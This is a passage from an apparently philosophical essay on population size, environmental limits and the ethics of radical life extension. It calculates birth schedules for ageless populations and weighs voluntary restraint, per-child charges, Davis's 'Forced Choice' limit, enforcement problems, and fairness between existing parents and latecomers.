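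Cafaro starts from a standard formula, in which environmental impact equals population × wealth per person × damage per unit of wealth. Hardly anyone wants to be poorer, and technology has so far tended to increase our total impact. Population is the one factor people are already reducing by choice. Over the past 50 years, wild vertebrate populations shrank by 69% while human numbers doubled. Where people have left the land, as in parts of rural Europe, large animals have returned.

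Cafaro thinks it reckless to count on better farming to let 10 billion people live sustainably. He cites a study which found that present farming methods could feed only 3.4 billion people within safe environmental limits, and that feeding 10.2 billion would mean changing what people eat and moving farmland across the world. So his definition depends on whether a smaller population would improve our chances, and doesn't require proof that nothing else could work.

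Lower birth rates shrink a population too slowly to help much with climate change in the next few decades. Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, notes that about three quarters of the Americans who will be alive in 2050 have already been born, so 10% fewer births would make the population only 2.5% smaller by then. Cafaro answers that no other remedy is quick either, and cites an estimate that slower population growth could provide 40% of the emission cuts needed this century to keep warming below 2°C. Kuruc is right about the next few decades. Cafaro's case is stronger for farmland and wildlife, which will remain under pressure after emissions stop.

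Long lives make Cafaro's remedy very slow. A population declining by 0.83% a year falls from 10 billion to 3.4 billion in about 130 years. The long-lived shrinking population would take over 2,100 years to fall that far, and nearly 1,100 even with no births. A society of people who don't age would have to solve its environmental problems while its population stayed near its starting size.

Cafaro's argument is also about size, so it supports shrinking the population only until it is sustainable. Spears and Geruso argue for stabilising the population and don't claim to know the best level, so their position is closer to Cafaro's than it seems. They disagree mainly about how far the population should fall before it stabilises.

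Cafaro counts the return of wildlife as a gain because he thinks that life of every kind is good. Theories based on welfare may not support this. Mogensen points out that most wild animals probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, even if their lives are good. On the critical-level view, the loss of wildlife would then count in humanity's favour. A lower critical level for animals avoids this, but a large enough number of ants could then outweigh any number of flourishing people. On the total view, much depends on whether wild animals' lives are good on balance, and nobody knows whether they are. Farm animals matter too, since the United States alone raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007.

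Marois and Lutz (2026), in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, dispute that decline would make people poorer. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, cites them in arguing that governments' fears about low birth rates are unwarranted. Even if they are right, the missing lives are still a loss on the total view. John Q (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, observes that most explicit arguments about population size come from consequentialists, and that thinkers in other traditions either avoid the question or have little to say about it.

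The argument from reproductive rights is mostly about what governments might do to stop a decline. Kritik Bakis' *The Depopulation Panic* (2025) warns that alarm could lead some governments to restrict contraception and push women out of work. Geruso and Spears share this worry, and say that attempts to force people to have more or fewer children have done terrible harm, with little clear effect on fertility. This is a strong objection to coercion, but a decline could be bad even if coercion would be worse.

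A society can also raise births without coercion. Spears and Geruso note that pregnancy is a free choice in both France and South Korea, yet the French birth rate is more than twice as high. They would make parenthood easier and leave the decision to each person, while Cafaro would offer contraception and education about the benefits of small families. The shrinking population would stay constant instead of declining endlessly if each woman had about one more child in a life of 1,000 years.

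## Choosing a rule for births

The long-lived population stays constant only if women average two children each over lives of about 1,000 years, and nothing guarantees that they will. People might choose to restrain themselves, governments might charge people who stop ageing or limit how many children they have, or everyone might wait and see. Each approach must eventually lead to a workable pattern of births, so it helps to calculate one first.

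### Two children in a thousand years

Suppose the long-lived population has settled into its final age structure. Every woman has her first child at age a and another every s years for as long as she lives. Her chance of living to age a is exp(−0.001a). Adding up her chances of being alive for the first birth, the second and so on gives her average number of children:

exp(−0.001a) ÷ (1 − exp(−0.001s)).

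The population is constant when this equals two.

| Age at first child | Years between children | Women who live to have a child | Women who live to have two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 664 | 97% | 50% |
| 100 | 602 | 90% | 50% |
| 375 | 421 | 69% | 45% |
| 500 | 361 | 61% | 42% |

Allowing an early first child and then requiring a very long wait gives the most women a child. A yearly lottery for the 10 million births would do much worse, because each of the 5 billion women would have a 1 in 500 chance of winning each year, and about a third would die without winning. The waits in the table would be shorter if some women didn't want children. If a fifth of women had none, the others could start at 30 and have another child every 491 years.

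Having first children early does make the transition harder. In the earlier projection with one child per woman, the population rose from 10 billion to 12.1 billion. A society without room for that many people would have to make some young people wait to have children.

Having a second child at 694 would also require either lasting fertility or frozen embryos. *Bioethics, Reproduction, and Extending Life* (2025) mentions a child born in 2020 from an embryo frozen in 1992, a much shorter gap than seven centuries.

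### Restraint, or no rule at all

A rule for births may be unnecessary. Two thirds of people already live in places where fertility is below 2.1 children per woman, according to United Nations figures that More reports. *Is Concern With Overpopulation a Good Argument Against Radical Life Extension?* predicts that industrialisation will keep fertility low, and IEET's *Longevity = Overpopulation* adds that women who aged more slowly would not need to rush to have children. In *Immortal ethics* (2004), the bioethicist John Harris finds the consequences of longer lives challenging, but not daunting enough to justify regulation.

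That position is reasonable while fertility stays well below two. But mistakes would last a very long time, because half the children born in an unexpected baby boom would still be alive 693 years later.

Voluntary restraint is more demanding than having no rule, because people have to limit how many children they have for the sake of others. The demographer Kingsley Davis doubted that family planning programmes would do enough to slow population growth. Contraception lets people have the number of children they want, which may not be the number that keeps a population constant. Hickey, Rieder and Earl begin their list of ways to lower fertility with clearly noncoercive measures that give people more choice, but these may not keep a population constant either.

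Restraint also has to be widespread. If one woman in ten had a child every century from the age of 20, those women would have about ten children each on average. The other nine in ten would have to average 1.1 to keep the overall average at two. They might not be willing for long to have fewer children so that others could have ten.

A little evidence suggests that people would accept fewer births in exchange for longer lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 members of the British public, in which 69% preferred a population of 2 million living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75 years. Once people were living 150 years, respondents began to favour more people over even longer lives. The population of 2 million would have 96% fewer years of life in total, so respondents may have paid little attention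 to the numbers. It is also much easier to choose between imaginary populations than to give up having a child of one's own.

### Charging people who stop ageing

Kuruc and Manley suggest that if extra people turned out to make everyone else worse off, society could require those who choose not to age to offset the harm. According to Wareham's endorsement, Davis's book *New Methuselahs* proposes lotteries for having children and extra taxes on people who extend their lives.

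A flat yearly charge for not ageing would discourage people from taking the treatment but not from having children, because someone with no children would pay as much as someone with ten. To lower births, the charge has to rise with the number of children.

*Global Warming and the Population Externality* calculates a tax of this kind, equal to the harm a birth does to others under a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. The tax is 5% of a parent's lifetime income per child just after the cap begins and 21% in the long run. The best population size would then be about a quarter of what households would choose on their own. These figures depend on the climate model used, but they suggest that a charge would have to be large to reflect the full harm.

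Long lives make such a charge harder to set. Suppose each extra person costs everyone else $1,000 a year. That comes to $80,000 over 80 years and $1 million over 1,000 years. But governments usually discount future costs, and at 2% a year these totals are worth about $40,000 and $50,000 today. The charge for a child who lives 12.5 times as long would be only a quarter higher.

Charges also let the rich have both long lives and large families. In a society where wealth builds up over centuries, a 400-year-old could easily afford a fifth child while a 30-year-old struggled to pay for a first. Exempting the first child from the charge would remove the worst of this inequality.

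### Davis's Forced Choice

In ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, Davis summarises his main proposal, which he calls Forced Choice. People who take life extension must accept a limit on how many children they have, while people who want a normal lifespan may have as many as they like. If those who take life extension live 150 years on average and the aim is to keep population growth to a third, the limit is 0.5 children per woman, or one child for every two women.

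This figure matches the earlier formula for a founding generation that has not yet had children. With 0.5 children per woman, each generation is a quarter the size of the last, so a billion founders and all their descendants total 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 1.33 billion. In the running example, where most people have already had their children, the same limit would add at most an eighth. The limit could only be temporary, because a population that kept to it would eventually die out.

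Davis also claims that at 1.5 children per woman, a billion people living 150 years would triple and then stay at 3 billion indefinitely. The population could triple if everyone were young at the start, since the first five generations would total about 3 billion (1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32). But it couldn't stay at 3 billion, because each new generation would be a quarter smaller than the last.

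Davis gives two main justifications. One is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows governments to restrict liberty to prevent harm to others. Overpopulation would harm people who can't afford life extension or don't want it. The other is consent, since anyone who takes the treatment has chosen the limit on children that comes with it. People might object that having to choose harms them too. Davis replies that if not getting what you want counted as harm, governments couldn't even ban drunk driving. He adds that the right to medical help may extend only to a normal lifespan, in which case nobody has a right to life extension, let alone to life extension with unlimited children.

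The appeal to a normal lifespan is the weakest part. Wohns and Promislow (2025), in *Lessons for Responsible Geroscience From the History of Longevity*, point out that advances since the mid-nineteenth century have changed what people consider natural. *Bioethics, Reproduction, and Extending Life* asks whether people 200 years ago would have been right to refuse treatments that extended lives to today's length. If they would have been wrong, it is hard to see why the right to treatment should stop at today's length.

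The same chapter casts doubt on the argument from consent. If most people lived much longer, training and mortgages might lengthen to match, leaving anyone with a normal lifespan fewer years to enjoy the results. Many people would then take the treatment, and accept the limit that comes with it, mainly to keep up with everyone else. The case for a limit therefore depends mainly on the harm principle, which supports one only where overpopulation is a real danger.

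Rafi, in *The Life-Legacy Tradeoff*, proposes a version that looks stricter, in which nobody could have biological children while taking the treatment, but anyone who stopped would become eligible again. This might hardly limit births. If the treatment only halts ageing, someone who paused it for two years to have a child would age by two years, and someone who did so for ten children would age by 20. If it could also reverse ageing, they could undo this after resuming treatment.

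### Could anyone enforce a limit?

In the ORBITER article, Davis asks how a government would keep track of who has had the treatment and stop them from having too many children, but he sets the question aside and names no penalty. The obvious penalty is to withdraw the treatment. For an ageless person of 40, that would reduce their remaining life expectancy from 1,000 years to about 40. Michigan Technology Law Review's *Methuselah's Third Strike* (2020) discusses a similar problem with refusing treatment to prisoners. It warns that this could be intolerably cruel, since it could shorten a bank robber's life by decades for a crime that doesn't usually carry the death penalty. Withdrawing treatment to punish someone for having a baby would be crueller still, and the child would also lose a parent.

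Fines are milder, but rich people could treat them as a price. Rafi would check eligibility at the clinic, with allowances for unplanned pregnancies, and would rely on international treaties to stop people from going abroad. These checks could work for a treatment that people needed every year, but would be useless after a single injection that lasted for life.

Davis and Davoudpour consider an objection based on these difficulties: if society probably can't impose the limit, radical life extension will probably lead to severe overpopulation, so developing it is wrong. They reject this conclusion and defend their reply against two further objections.

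Answering the objection does not require assuming perfect enforcement. If the limit were one child per woman and half of all women had three, the average would still be only two. But if the rule-breakers had a child every century, one woman in nine would be enough to bring the average to two. A limit could therefore work even if many women had one or two extra children, but not if a sizeable minority ignored it for their whole lives.

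The objection also assumes that people would have too many children without a limit, and that the resulting harm would outweigh the benefits of ending ageing. Neither is certain. If fertility stayed at one child per woman, the failure of a limit wouldn't matter.

China's one-child policy provides little evidence about whether a government could hold births down for centuries among people who wanted more children. According to More, Chinese fertility had already fallen from 6 to less than 3 children per woman before the policy began in 1978–80, so it is hard to credit the policy with the fall.

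*Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* raises the opposite concern, that life extension could lead governments to restrict births. It suggests that forgoing life extension could be an act of love because it avoids this risk. The risk is a reason to look for milder rules, but a weak reason to let people die when births are already low.

### Fairness between parents and latecomers

When death rates fall in the running example, people over 30 have already had their children and younger people have not. If a limit ignored existing children, both groups would get long lives, but the older group would have families of the usual size while the younger group would have far fewer children.

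A rule that counted existing children would be worse. A mother of three might have to refuse life-extending treatment because of children she had before it existed. Because families are much larger in Africa than in Europe, such a rule would also exclude far more Africans than Europeans. A fairer rule would offer everyone the treatment but make people who already have children wait longer to have another.

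These cases bring the interest in staying alive into conflict with the interest in having children. Cutas (2008), in *Life extension, overpopulation and the right to life*, argues that the right to life takes precedence over the right to reproduce. This would permit a limit on births but rule out enforcing it by withholding treatment. But the autonomy that Han and de Magalhães appeal to also protects decisions about having children. A 1969 United Nations resolution, quoted by Judge (2024), gives parents the "exclusive right to determine freely and responsibly the number and spacing" of their children. A compulsory wait of 664 years would conflict with that right, unless "responsibly" means that parents must consider the interests of others.

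People seem to have a much stronger interest in having a first child than in having a fourth. This is another reason to prefer a rule that allows an early first child followed by a long wait, since under it hardly anyone would have to choose between living and becoming a parent.

Any rule should also work without anyone deciding who makes a suitable parent. *The problem with reproductive freedom* distinguishes writers who worry about how many people there are from writers with eugenics-inspired views about what kind of people they should be. An official with only a few births to grant could easily move from the first concern to the second. A fixed interval for everyone gives officials less opportunity to do so.

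Unequal access to the treatment makes choosing a rule harder. Under Forced Choice, people who couldn't afford the treatment would keep their freedom to have children, but only because they were going to die. Davis argues in the World Economic Forum article that other people's long lives may make such deaths somewhat worse, but not enough to justify a ban, just as nobody would ban other expensive treatments that some people can't afford. Kuruc and Manley expect insurers and national health systems to subsidise the treatment because they would save so much on diseases of old age. They also note that gains in life expectancy have reached the world's poor faster than gains in income have. Still, Hughes and colleagues' estimates suggest that the poorest countries could wait a long time for the treatment.

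### When births fall short

If people choose to have too few children to replace deaths, a society has to decide whether to encourage more births. Some governments already do. Weil mentions that in 2024 China introduced "birth support policies" and Russia banned "child-free propaganda". Support for parents gives people more options, while the Russian law restricts what they may say about not having children.

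Supporting an ageing population would be a poor reason for encouraging births among people who don't age. Adair Turner argues on interest.co.nz that even today the standard figures exaggerate the problem. About half of the expected rise in Britain's dependency ratio disappears if retirement ages rise with life expectancy, and having fewer children also means fewer dependants.

The effects of births on other people are a better reason. If an extra child harms others, a tax can make parents take that into account, and if the child's ideas benefit others, the same reasoning supports a subsidy. The total view also supports helping people to have children for the sake of the children's own lives. But no one has a duty to become pregnant just because the outcome would be good. UNFPA's *The problem with ‘too many’* objects to co-opting women's reproductive choices to solve overpopulation, and the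 objection applies equally to co-opting them to raise the birth rate.

It also shows the problem with relying on consent to justify Forced Choice. A government could offer life extension only to people who agreed to have two children, and they would also be free to refuse and live a normal lifespan. Anyone who thinks consent is enough to justify Davis's limit would have to accept this rule too. The harm principle is a much better way to distinguish the two rules, because having no children doesn't harm anyone in the way that overcrowding does.

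Governments could encourage births without any such condition by paying for fertility treatment late in life. *Bioethics, Reproduction, and Extending Life* distinguishes the freedom to have a child at 90 from a claim to public money for it. On one common view, the state owes people only treatments that restore normal human functioning, which would exclude fertility treatment at 90. But this view would also exclude treatment to stop ageing, so a state that paid for that could hardly refuse to pay for fertility treatment on the same grounds.
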